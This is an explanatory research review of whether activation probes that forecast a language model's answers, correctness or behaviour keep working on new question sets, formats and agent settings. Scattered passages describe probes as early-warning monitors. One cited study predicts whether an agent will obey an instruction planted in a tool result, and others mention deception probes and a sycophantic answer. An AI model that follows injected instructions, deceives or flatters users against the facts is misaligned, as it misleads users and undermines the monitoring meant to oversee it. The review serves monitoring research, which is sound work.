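# Do probes that predict a language model's choices work outside their training data?

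## What is a probe that predicts a model's choice, and what counts as a new distribution?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and estimates some property of the text or of what the model will do next. Researchers have used probes for about a decade to find out what information neural networks hold. More recently, they have used them to forecast what a model will do. After the model has processed a question but before it starts to answer, a probe can estimate which option the model will pick, whether the answer will be right, or whether the model will refuse.

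One reason to want such forecasts is to save computation, since many models write a long explanation before they answer. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, built a system that returns the probe's estimate in place of the answer when the probe is confident enough, and otherwise lets the model write. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, use a probe to pass questions that a model will probably get wrong to a stronger model. The other reason is early warning. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) lists medical, legal and financial question answering as settings where an operator may prefer to block a bad answer before it begins. The need for early warning is even clearer with agents, which are models that act through software tools, because nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent.

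In real use, a probe will run on inputs that differ from its training data. A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the two. An in-distribution test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Transfer is performance on a source not used to train or tune the probe.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, before a language model processes it. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and d = 4,096.

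In each layer, attention moves information between positions by adding to each token's vector a weighted mix of information from that token and the earlier ones. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately and adds its own result. Because layers only add to the vector, after any layer it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

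Here, an activation is usually the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token, so a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 1,600 activations. Attention runs only backwards, so only the activations at the last prompt token can contain information from the whole prompt. The model also computes its first output token from that position.

### How researchers build a probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use a typical method in *No Answer Needed*. They run a model on thousands of trivia questions and store the activation at the last token of each question. They then have the model answer without random sampling and compare each answer with a reference answer. They label each activation 1 if the answer that followed was right and 0 if it was wrong. They don't change the model's weights.

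What remains is to find a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score

s = w·h + b

comes out high for activations h with label 1 and low for those with label 0. The product w·h multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in h by its own weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the points where s = 0 form a flat boundary at right angles to it.

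Logistic regression finds w and b by trial and adjustment. It turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and lowers the average of the loss

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

over the training examples, where y is the label. A confident mistake costs far more than a confident hit: if y = 1, then p = 0.9 costs about 0.1 and p = 0.01 costs about 4.6.

The difference of class means needs no search at all. One averages the activations with label 1 to get μ₁, averages those with label 0 to get μ₀, and sets

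w = μ₁ − μ₀, s = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, with μ = (μ₀ + μ₁)/2.

This is the same linear form, with w rescaled to length one and the boundary halfway between the two averages.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions on the same data. Suppose every activation had just two coordinates, (t + f, f), where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f varies for reasons unrelated to truth. Logistic regression can separate the classes perfectly with w proportional to (1, −1), because the subtraction removes f. The difference of means gives (2, 0), the direction in which truth itself moves the activation. Logistic regression classifies these data better, but the difference of means is closer to the truth direction, so it is not obvious in advance which will work better on a new distribution.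 Probes can also be nonlinear, such as the small neural networks with millions of parameters that Bhatnagar and colleagues train for the same task.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels, but not whether the model uses that information. The probe's direction w may also follow a shortcut feature, one that tracks the label in the training data but not in general. For example, if a model mostly fails on questions about obscure people, w may track how obscure the person is.

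Probes are also limited in principle. The activation at the last prompt token is a fixed function of the prompt, so it cannot carry information about the outcome that the full prompt lacks, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves. A probe can at best make the information in the prompt easier to extract. Comparing the probe with a text baseline, a classifier that sees only the words of the input, shows how much the activations add in practice.

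### What the probe predicts, and when

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" and the model is about to answer "Sydney". Four kinds of probe would each have a different task here.

An answer probe predicts which answer the model will give, right or wrong, so it should output "Sydney". Its labels come from the model's replies, so no answer key is needed. A correctness probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right, so it should output "wrong". Labeling its training data requires comparing replies with a reference. A truth probe classifies statements or answers that the model is reading or has written as true or false. Given "The capital of Australia is Sydney", it should output "false", regardless of what the model believes or would have answered. A behavior probe flags a kind of conduct, such as deception or the disclosure of a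 secret. In this case the relevant conduct is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user against the facts. A person or another model usually has to judge which replies show the conduct, and two judges may disagree about what counts.

When a probe reads the model's activations matters as much as what it predicts. At the last prompt token, the model has not yet produced any output, so any correct prediction is a forecast. Ashok and May probe at this point. In their running example, the model must choose whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit or resorb bone, and it writes an explanation before naming option A or B. The probe reads the activations at the colon that ends the prompt.

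A probe can also read the model's activations at the reasoning tokens, the text the model writes before its answer. Its prediction is then only partly a forecast, because the reasoning may already have revealed the answer. Once the explanation about osteoclasts has reached the word "reabsorption", for example, a reader can tell that the answer will be B, so a probe that predicts B adds little. The earlier in the reasoning a probe predicts the answer correctly, the more its prediction counts as a forecast.

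A probe that reads the answer tokens is checking a choice the model has already made. Bhatnagar and colleagues run their detector on the question alone and with the answer included, and the second mode requires the answer text. Truth probes mostly do this kind of checking too, since they read the end of a finished statement. They are still relevant here because researchers build them the same way and the same distribution shifts can break them.

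A probe can forecast an agent's choices at many points. Each time a tool returns a result, the result is added to the agent's prompt and the agent chooses a new action. Gao reads the activations at the first such point after a tool result introduces a planted instruction, to predict whether the agent will carry out that instruction.

### Ranking is not the same as raising an alarm

Most studies grade a probe by its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

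AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻).

If a probe scores two positive cases 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one positive and one negative case. The positive case scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is five out of six, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An operator who wants to stop bad answers also needs a threshold. The catch rate is the share of positives that score above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that do. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 gives a catch rate of one half and a false-alarm rate of zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both positives but also flags one of the three negatives. Because false alarms waste money and try people's patience, evaluators often fix the false-alarm rate, at 5% say, and report the catch rate there. Two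 probes with equal AUROC can have very different catch rates at the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose a new prompt template raises every score by 0.5. The positives now score 1.4 and 0.9, and the negatives score 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But with the old threshold of 0.7, two of the three negatives now trigger an alarm. If the template had lowered every score by 0.5 instead, none of the examples would trigger one.

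If a shift adds the same vector c to every activation, it adds w·c to every score. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores. A high AUROC on new data therefore means that some threshold would work there, but the operator's existing threshold may not. Finding a new one takes labelled cases from the new source.

Gao derives the minimum number of harmless cases needed to set the alarm threshold. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases and wants 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is at most α. The threshold could be too low because all m cases happened to score low, which has probability (1 − α)^m when the true rate is α. Keeping this probability at or below 0.05 requires m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α), or at least 59 cases for α = 5%. The guarantee covers only future cases from the same distribution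 and does not indicate how many bad cases the alarm will catch.

Ashok and May's early-exit system depends on the same assumption. They look for a confidence level above which the probe agrees with the model's eventual answer at least 90% of the time on a validation set, and let the model write its own answer when the probe's confidence is lower. The method's formal guarantee no longer applies under a distribution shift, because it requires the validation and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that one could shuffle them together without changing their statistics.

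Deployment adds two further complications. First, false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a harmless task, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will occur in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of such tasks. Second, bad cases may be rare. If a monitor catches 80% of bad cases and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones, 94% of its alarms are correct when half of all cases are bad, but only 14% are correct when one case in a hundred is bad. Its AUROC is the same in both situations.

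### The kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers changes of very different size. The main ones in this literature are these:

- New questions of a familiar type. Ashok and May train on several multiple-choice datasets and test on OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice dataset.
- A new answer format. TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, calls for free answers, whereas MMLU-Pro offers a list of options. Bhatnagar and colleagues use both.
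- A new subject. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues train on trivia and test on, among other things, the mathematical word problems of GSM8K.
- A new writing style, with the content held fixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) presents "The city of Paris is in France." on its own and also inside a request to label the statement true or false. Rewriting encyclopedia prose as chat slang is a shift of the same kind.
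- A new source of the responses. On-policy data are text that the probed model produced itself under ordinary sampling; off-policy data come from another writer, or the researcher forced them on the model. A deception probe might train on scripted lies and later face lies the model came up with.
- Longer outputs. A probe might train on one-line answers and then face answers that follow pages of reasoning. Inputs can lengthen too: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) leaves long prompts out of training because of their cost, and has a test set whose prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.
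- Tool-using agents. A probe that trained on chat questions might have to monitor a model that reads web pages, calls programs and acts over many steps.

Real tests usually change several things at once. Going from TriviaQA to MMLU-Pro changes the format, subject and difficulty of the questions, and the change in difficulty also changes the share of questions the model gets right. If the probe's score falls, the test alone cannot show which change caused the drop.

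### Testing transfer without peeking

The simplest way to test transfer is to train on one dataset and test on the others. A leave-one-out test makes better use of the data. With eight datasets, you train on seven and test on the eighth, then repeat until each has been left out once. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this test, which it calls leave-one-dataset-out, to classifiers of malicious prompts. The average score across rounds estimates performance on a new dataset that resembles the old ones, but the worst score is often more informative.

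How well a leave-one-out test measures performance on new distributions depends largely on what is left out. Gao's agent data contain ten attempts at each task. If nine attempts went into training and the tenth into the test, a probe could score well by recognizing the task, so all ten have to go into either training or the test. Similarly, leaving out one of two datasets that share a template is an easy test, because the datasets barely differ.

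A subtler leak comes from the choice of layer. A 32-layer model has 32 places to put the probe. If researchers choose the layer that scores highest on the target dataset, they have used the target's labels to tune the probe, and the result no longer measures transfer. Luck alone can then produce a decent score. With 50 positive and 50 negative test cases, the AUROC of a worthless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best of 32 independent worthless probes would average about 0.62. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is always in the probe's favor.

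Choosing the layer before the test avoids this problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer and don't use the other datasets for that choice. Bhatnagar and colleagues pick the best layer for each dataset in their main comparison, but use layer 19 for every transfer test with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct because, they argue, tuning on the target dataset would defeat the test. The token position, the regularization strength and the sign of the score should also be fixed in advance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 on a new dataset has failed, and flipping the sign of its score afterwards to report 0.7 uses the labels that the probe was supposed to do without.

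## Do probes that forecast a model's answer work on question sets they were not trained on?

Ashok and May trained answer probes on 27 text-classification datasets by their count (their appendix lists 26) and tested some of the probes on held-out datasets. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topic, toxicity and fact verification. On each dataset, Llama 3.1 8B wrote an explanation and then an answer. Each probe was a linear classifier on the output of layer 18 of the model's 32 layers at the last prompt token.

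They also reduced every multiple-choice question to the correct option and one random wrong option, and every sentiment scale to positive or not positive. They did this because the transfer test requires all datasets for a task to have the same number of classes, but having only two makes the answer easier to forecast than a choice among four or five options.

On all eight multiple-choice datasets, the probe matched the model's eventual answer more often than chance. The match rate was 88% on ARC (school science questions) but much lower on MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), MMLU (a broad academic test) and PiQA (everyday physics). Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train the probe, and probes on larger Llama models did better. On one reading-comprehension dataset, a probe on the first quarter of the question's tokens did little better than chance, and most of the improvement in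 match rate came at the very end of the prompt.

### How the confidence threshold works

Ashok and May set the confidence threshold in their early-exit system using conformal prediction, a general method for turning a classifier's scores into predictions with a known error rate.

The standard version starts from n validation examples that the probe did not see in training. Each one gets the score

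s = 1 − p(y),

where y is the answer the model went on to give and p(y) is the probability the probe assigned to it. A low score means a good forecast. The operator picks a tolerable error rate α, sorts the scores from low to high and takes the k-th as the threshold q̂, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. For a new question, the system keeps every option whose score, 1 − p, is at most q̂. If q̂ is 0.3, an option needs a probability of at least 0.7. If the probe gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, only A remains, so the system returns it immediately. If the probe gives 0.6 and 0.4, neither option remains, and the model writes out its answer as usual.

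The guarantee rests on counting. Put the new question's score, computed for the answer the model will in fact give, together with the 99 old ones. If all 100 are exchangeable, every ordering of them is equally likely, so the new score has the same chance of landing at each of the 100 ranks. With probability 90/100 it is among the lowest 90, and then it cannot exceed q̂. In general,

Pr(s_new ≤ q̂) ≥ 1 − α.

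This holds even for a bad probe, which ends up with a high threshold and often keeps both options. But the argument depends on the new score being equally likely to take any rank. If the new questions come from a dataset on which the probe forecasts badly, their scores will mostly rank near the top, and the true error rate can be anything.

The guarantee also covers all questions together, not only the ones the system answers early, so it can hold even when many early answers are wrong. Suppose the system answers 20 of 100 questions early and gets 10 of them wrong, while both options remain for the other 80. The model's eventual answer is then among the remaining options for 90 of the 100 questions, although half of the early answers are wrong. Ashok and May state the guarantee as if it applied to each early answer, but that does not follow from the counting argument.

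In their experiments they instead apply the rule of 90% agreement on the validation set, taking the lowest probability q at which

(validation examples with top probability ≥ q whose top option matches the model's answer) ÷ (validation examples with top probability ≥ q) ≥ 0.9.

If no q achieves this, the model always writes its own answer. The rule uses the right quantity, how often the early answers match the model's own, but estimates it from a sample. If only 20 validation examples clear the threshold and 18 of them match, the rule is satisfied, although a probe whose true agreement is 80% would do that well about one time in five. Thousands of validation examples make this a minor worry, but they don't help when the dataset changes, because they only show how often a probability of, say, 0.85 is right on the old questions.

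### More saved, more lost

Ashok and May first tested the early-exit system on held-out questions from each dataset. They then ran a leave-one-out test on the multiple-choice and sentiment datasets, in which both the probe's training data and the examples used to set its threshold came from other datasets.

| Test | Datasets | Inference cost saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 27, five tasks | 65% on average | +0.46 points on average, −1.34 at worst |
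| Leave-one-out | multiple-choice and sentiment only | 81% on average | −2.3 points on average |
| OpenBookQA held out | 1 | 68% | −0.4 points |

The probes clearly generalized to some extent. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, a system trained without any of those questions skipped about two thirds of the computation with almost no loss of accuracy.

The average savings in the first two rows, 65% and 81%, are not directly comparable because the first average includes topic, toxicity and fact-verification datasets that the second leaves out. If sentiment is an easy task for early exit, the average would go up without any change in how the probes behave.

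The probes seem to have answered a larger share of multiple-choice questions early when the datasets were outside their training data, assuming that savings roughly track the share of questions answered. In distribution, the threshold let the probe answer 37% of the multiple-choice test questions on average. The appendix lists eight multiple-choice and ten sentiment datasets. Even if the system had saved all the computation on the sentiment datasets, it would have had to save an average of 57% on the multiple-choice ones for the overall savings to reach 81%.

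An overconfident probe would behave this way. The pooled threshold could cause overconfidence because, if the rule requires 90% agreement across all seven datasets combined, high agreement on the easy ones can offset low agreement on the hard ones, making the threshold too lenient for a hard dataset on its own. Alternatively, training on seven datasets may make the probe better, in which case its confidence may be justified. Telling these explanations apart would require the agreement rate among early answers on each held-out dataset, but Ashok and May report only compute use and accuracy for the transfer test.

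Accuracy is a poor substitute for agreement. On a question with two options, whenever the probe's answer differs from the model's, exactly one of them is right. Each disagreement therefore either spoils a right answer or repairs a wrong one, and

accuracy loss = share of questions spoiled − share repaired.

A loss of 0.4 points on OpenBookQA could mean that the probe misjudged the model on 0.4% of the questions. It could equally mean 10%, with 5.2% being right answers made wrong and 4.8% wrong answers made right. Ashok and May found that the probe tends to misjudge the model on questions where the model tends to be wrong, which is how they explain the slight rise in accuracy in distribution. This helps someone who wants correct answers with less computation, but it makes accuracy a poor measure of how well the probe predicts what the model will do.

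The held-out datasets were also fairly similar to the training datasets. OpenBookQA, ARC and a third dataset, QASC, all consist of school science questions, so holding out one leaves two similar datasets in training. One of the sentiment datasets, AuditorSentiment, is a relabelled version of another, Financial PhraseBank. All the multiple-choice datasets had two options after the simplification. This is a much smaller shift than the one from trivia to mathematics, where many correctness probes fail. A text baseline might also forecast the model's verdict on a new sentiment dataset nearly as well, because the words of a film review mostly reveal its sentiment. Ashok and May compare their system only with ordinary written reasoning, so it is unknown how much the activations add.

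They also tried the method on other behaviors, but only with in-distribution tests. When the model had to reason aloud and then answer or decline, the probe's confidence was high enough to make a forecast on 15% of the questions in one dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions, 44% in another, and 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests. Over 90% of those forecasts were correct. The probe could forecast low confidence in the model's answer in only about 4% of cases. On multiple-choice questions, it could often predict which option the model would choose, but it did no better than chance at predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong.

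### Other evidence that answers form early

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, ran a second transfer test of answer probes. They asked eight models of seven to eight billion parameters to explain first and then choose an answer, and trained small neural networks on the prompt activations to forecast the choice among five classes. Probes trained on either CommonsenseQA or SocialIQA and tested on the other beat the random baseline. The paper reports the test score of the best combination of layer and probe size, out of eleven sizes, and this score is inflated if the test data influenced the selection. Still, forecasting among five classes is harder than Ashok and May's task, and two independent groups have now found some transfer between multiple-choice datasets.

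Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did not test transfer, but their results help to explain when a forecast is possible. They gave five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four yes-or-no tasks: spotting anachronisms, judging whether an action is socially acceptable, judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and simple logical deduction. Each task had 500 training and 500 test examples. The probe was a difference of class means at the last token before the model began its chain of thought (its written reasoning).

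The AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social judgments, between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic. These are the test scores of the best layer for each model and task, so they are too high, but only slightly, because there were 500 test examples.

Cox and colleagues attribute the weak results on logic to the models working out the answer while they write. This fits the differences between tasks, since written reasoning improved accuracy most on logic, where the answer may not yet exist when the probe is applied. It is a poor fit for the differences between models on logic. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points of accuracy from reasoning and had the highest AUROC, 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.688. Even when reasoning doesn't make a small model more accurate, it may still lead to an answer that the prompt activations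 don't determine.

They also tested whether the probe's direction, w, affects the answer by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote. This changed answers much more often than adding random directions of the same length at right angles to w. The abstract in ICML's listing, titled *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, gives the rate for w as over 50%. They acknowledge that some of the effect may be a direct push on the final answer token, because they kept adding the vector while the model wrote its answer.

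On GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, Cox and colleagues' probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and adding the direction changed hardly any answers. Probe results on one kind of model are therefore weak evidence about another kind. Cox and colleagues also converted each direction into the vocabulary tokens it most favors, and for the anachronism task they found general concepts such as "impossible" rather than "yes" or "no". This evidence is thin, because the token lists for the smallest Gemma model are mostly noise. But if the directions do represent such concepts, a probe trained on the anachronism task has learned something about anachronisms, and there is no reason to expect it to forecast the model's social judgments.

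Researchers can also read a model's early answer without a probe. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a language model fine-tuned to predict news events. They inserted an empty reasoning block after the prompt to make the model answer immediately, then compared this forced answer with the most common answer in ten runs with normal reasoning. The two matched on 67% of ordinary test questions, 64% of questions from late-2025 Al Jazeera articles, and 56% of those from early 2026. The questions require free-form answers, so chance matches are unlikely, and normal runs don't always agree with each other either.

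The decline in the match rate from 67% to 56% may reflect a change in the prompts as well as in the questions. The prompts for the first two sets include retrieved news articles and average about 2,900 tokens, while those for early 2026 have no articles and average 632. The match rate fell by three points when the source changed but the prompts stayed similar, and most of the drop came with the early-2026 set. Forced answering has no training data, so the decline is not a probe's failure to transfer. It suggests that the share of answers a model settles in advance can vary between question sets, which limits what any answer probe could achieve on a given set.

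The same experiment shows that forced and reasoned answers can be similarly accurate but often differ. On the ordinary test questions, a third of the forced answers differed from the reasoned ones, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. Sarfati and colleagues used forced answers to save computation. A simple classifier either accepts the forced answer or lets the model reason, depending on how widely the forced answer's probability is spread over different candidates. This saved 30–47% of the generated tokens across the three sets, with accuracy within about a point of full reasoning. Forced answering takes very little computation and needs no labels from the new dataset, so it is an obvious baseline for an answer probe.

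Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to forecast whether a model's answer will be right, and tested them on questions from other sources. For the 8B version of the forecaster, the average gap between the probe's probability and the actual share of right answers was 0.044 on ordinary test questions, 0.064 on sports news and 0.140 on Al Jazeera. A confidence threshold set on the ordinary test questions could therefore be quite inaccurate on Al Jazeera. They also trained a probe for a different model, Qwen3-8B, on a standard set of mathematics problems. On competition problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.894. This probe read the activations after the reasoning, just before the final answer.

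### Changing only how the question is asked

All these tests on new datasets change the questions but mostly keep the answer format. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and varied only the instruction. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked for a verdict on it. The instructions differed in the form of the reply, the meaning of the reply words, or whether the model had to judge if the answer was correct or if it was incorrect. Their probe is a truth probe, because its label is whether the proposed answer was correct, but it reads the activations just before the model gives its verdict.

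A probe fitted when the model had to reply "Yes" or "No" worked almost as well when the model had to reply with a letter, with the letters swapped, or with a sentence. On average, its AUROC was within 0.009 of that of a probe fitted to the new format. It did much worse when the instructions reversed the usual meaning of "Yes" and "No". Its AUROC fell from 0.815 with the normal question to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" and to 0.640 when "No" had to mean correct. On two other tasks, judging whether one statement follows from another and whether a reply is safe, the probe did no better than chance when the question was negated.

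A new probe fitted to the negated question reached an AUROC of 0.805, so the information was still in the activations. Jang and colleagues found that their original probe lost accuracy mainly where the model obeyed the reversed instruction. The probe had probably learned, in part, to detect an upcoming "Yes", which stops being a sign of a correct answer when the instruction changes what "Yes" means. Removing the few directions in which activations vary with the instruction brought the AUROC on the negated question back to 0.802.

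Small changes in wording can also affect how well probes work. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a test that shortened only the instructions around multiple-choice questions. Most AUROCs changed by a few points, and the largest drops were on questions with four options. The sensitive probes were those trained on trivia questions and tested on the same model.

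Reordering the options can change the model's answer as well as its activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shuffles the options of questions from 40 knowledge subjects and groups the questions by whether the model's usual answer stays the same. Its probe estimates correctness, so the result doesn't show whether an answer probe would predict the model's new choice. Cox and colleagues put the yes and no options in random order and labelled each example by the meaning of the answer, so a probe couldn't score well by detecting a preference for the letter A. But the order was random in both training and testing, so they didn't test whether a probe trained on one order works on another. The missing experiment would be to train an answer probe with the options in one order, test it on the same kind of questions in another order, and count separately the questions on which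 the model's answer changes.

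## Do probes that forecast whether the answer will be right carry over from trivia to other tasks?

Ashok and May's probes could often forecast which option a model would choose, but not whether the choice would be wrong. Correctness probes have done better on questions with free-form answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how far these probes transfer, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference-of-means direction on TriviaQA and used it unchanged on five other datasets. Four of these each cover one topic: the country a city is in, the birth year of a well-known person, the country that won an Olympic event, and adding, subtracting or multiplying two numbers. The fifth, GSM8K, contains word problems that take several steps.

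The table gives the AUROC for two of the models. The text baseline is a classifier, also trained on TriviaQA, whose only input is a numerical summary of the question from a separate model. For stated confidence, the researchers asked the model for the percentage chance that it would answer correctly.

| Test dataset | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Text baseline | Stated confidence | Qwen 2.5 7B: probe | Text baseline | Stated confidence |
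|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in distribution) | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.643 |
| Cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.842 | 0.708 | 0.758 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.800 | 0.723 | 0.637 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.586 | 0.622 | 0.531 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.400 | 0.517 |
| GSM8K | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.584 | 0.513 |

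The other four models show a similar pattern. Across all six, the probe's AUROC was 0.73–0.88 on cities, 0.68–0.83 on birth years and 0.78–0.86 on arithmetic. It was lower on medals, at 0.59–0.77, and at most 0.60 on GSM8K. For five of the six models, the probe did better on cities than on the trivia it was trained on. This is possible because AUROC also depends on the test questions, which are easier to rank when a dataset mixes very easy and very hard ones.

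### What the activations add

On TriviaQA itself, the activations seem to add little. The table's text baseline, a logistic regression, beat the probe for five of the six models. A stronger text baseline in the paper's appendix, built from decision trees, beat the probe for all six, with AUROCs of 0.83–0.90.

The ranking reversed on the new datasets, where the probe beat the logistic regression in 25 of 30 comparisons, including all 18 on cities, birth years and arithmetic. The decision trees were better on TriviaQA but worse than the logistic regression on every new dataset except arithmetic, where the results were mixed. A text classifier can learn which kinds of trivia question a model tends to miss, but that helps little with arithmetic. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses the term "transfer floor" for the score of a text classifier trained on the source data and run unchanged on the target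 data. The probe's results on cities and arithmetic, compared with this floor, are strong evidence that the activations carry information more general than the wording of trivia questions.

The trivia probe may be detecting something close to familiarity. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Questions to which the models replied "I don't know" scored lowest. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong answers, so part of the AUROC may come from forecasting that the model will decline to answer, which is probably easier than forecasting a confident mistake.

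Asking the model how confident it is can also work better than probing it. On arithmetic, the 70B model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.835 for the probe. The other five models' stated confidence was much less useful, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.62. The probe's result also depends on the layer. Layer 76 was best on TriviaQA, but at layer 32 the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.979 on arithmetic. Finding that layer required labelled arithmetic questions.

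### Arithmetic and word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that their probes falter on mathematical reasoning, although simple arithmetic was among the datasets to which the probes transferred best. The arithmetic result may be less impressive than it looks, because models of this size tend to add three-digit numbers correctly but multiply them incorrectly. A direction that merely separated multiplication from addition and subtraction could therefore score well. Separate results for each operation would show whether the probes can also predict which answers are right within an operation.

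The GSM8K test was also unusual because the solved examples in the prompt gave only a final number, so the models probably answered most problems without writing out any steps. Llama 3.3 70B got 36% of them right. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports 69% for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters that had room to write out its working. The probes therefore failed to transfer to problems that the models had to solve largely without written working, which is not how people normally use these models.

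A probe trained on trivia can fail on GSM8K either because the activations hold no information about whether the coming answer will be correct or because that information lies in a different direction. Training a probe on GSM8K itself helps tell these apart. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report the accuracy of such probes, with a threshold set on the training data. For every model, the GSM8K-trained direction classified 65–67% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for the TriviaQA-trained one. These figures seem to give right and wrong answers equal weight, because Mistral 7B solved only 11% of the problems, so always predicting failure would score 89% on unweighted accuracy. The activations therefore hold some information about correctness, but the signal is weak and the trivia direction mostly misses it. Even using GSM8K labels to choose the best layer raises the trivia direction's AUROC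 only to 0.55–0.68.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a more extreme case in which the signal lies in a different direction on a new dataset. A probe trained on questions about common misconceptions scored below chance on HaluEval, a hallucination dataset, while a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

A probe can rank new questions well and still classify them poorly with its old threshold. On cities, the trivia probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy with the threshold from TriviaQA was 50%, compared with 77% for a probe trained on cities. On arithmetic, the 70B model's trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.835 but an accuracy of 52%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on arithmetic.

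### Why trivia is a better training set than cities or medals

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained probes on each of the other datasets and tested them on all the rest. Each direction worked reasonably well on its own dataset, and some transferred, but TriviaQA gave the best transfer overall. They attribute this to TriviaQA's variety, which leaves fewer dataset-specific patterns for a probe to learn. The number of training examples mattered less, as about 160 trivia questions gave a usable direction and 2,560 did as well as the full training set, although transfer to arithmetic needed the most examples.

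The directions from the small datasets were mostly close to orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. Cities and birth years were an exception, and these two were also more closely aligned with trivia. For difference-of-means probes, the angle has a direct effect on transfer. Let d_A be the difference of means (right minus wrong answers) on dataset A, and d_B the same difference on dataset B. A probe from A scores activations along w = d_A/‖d_A‖, so on B the average score of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by

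w·d_B = ‖d_B‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two differences. At a right angle the gap is zero, and the probe typically ranks B's questions no better than chance.

A probe can still transfer when the cosine is small. Suppose the averages on B are 10 units apart and cos θ is 0.2, so the gap along w is 2 units. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC is still 0.76. Sampling error also makes directions look more different than they are, because each estimated direction contains some random error, and random errors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. With small datasets, part of the measured angle may come from this noise. On some datasets, the probe may also have found cues that merely correlate with correctness there, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect.

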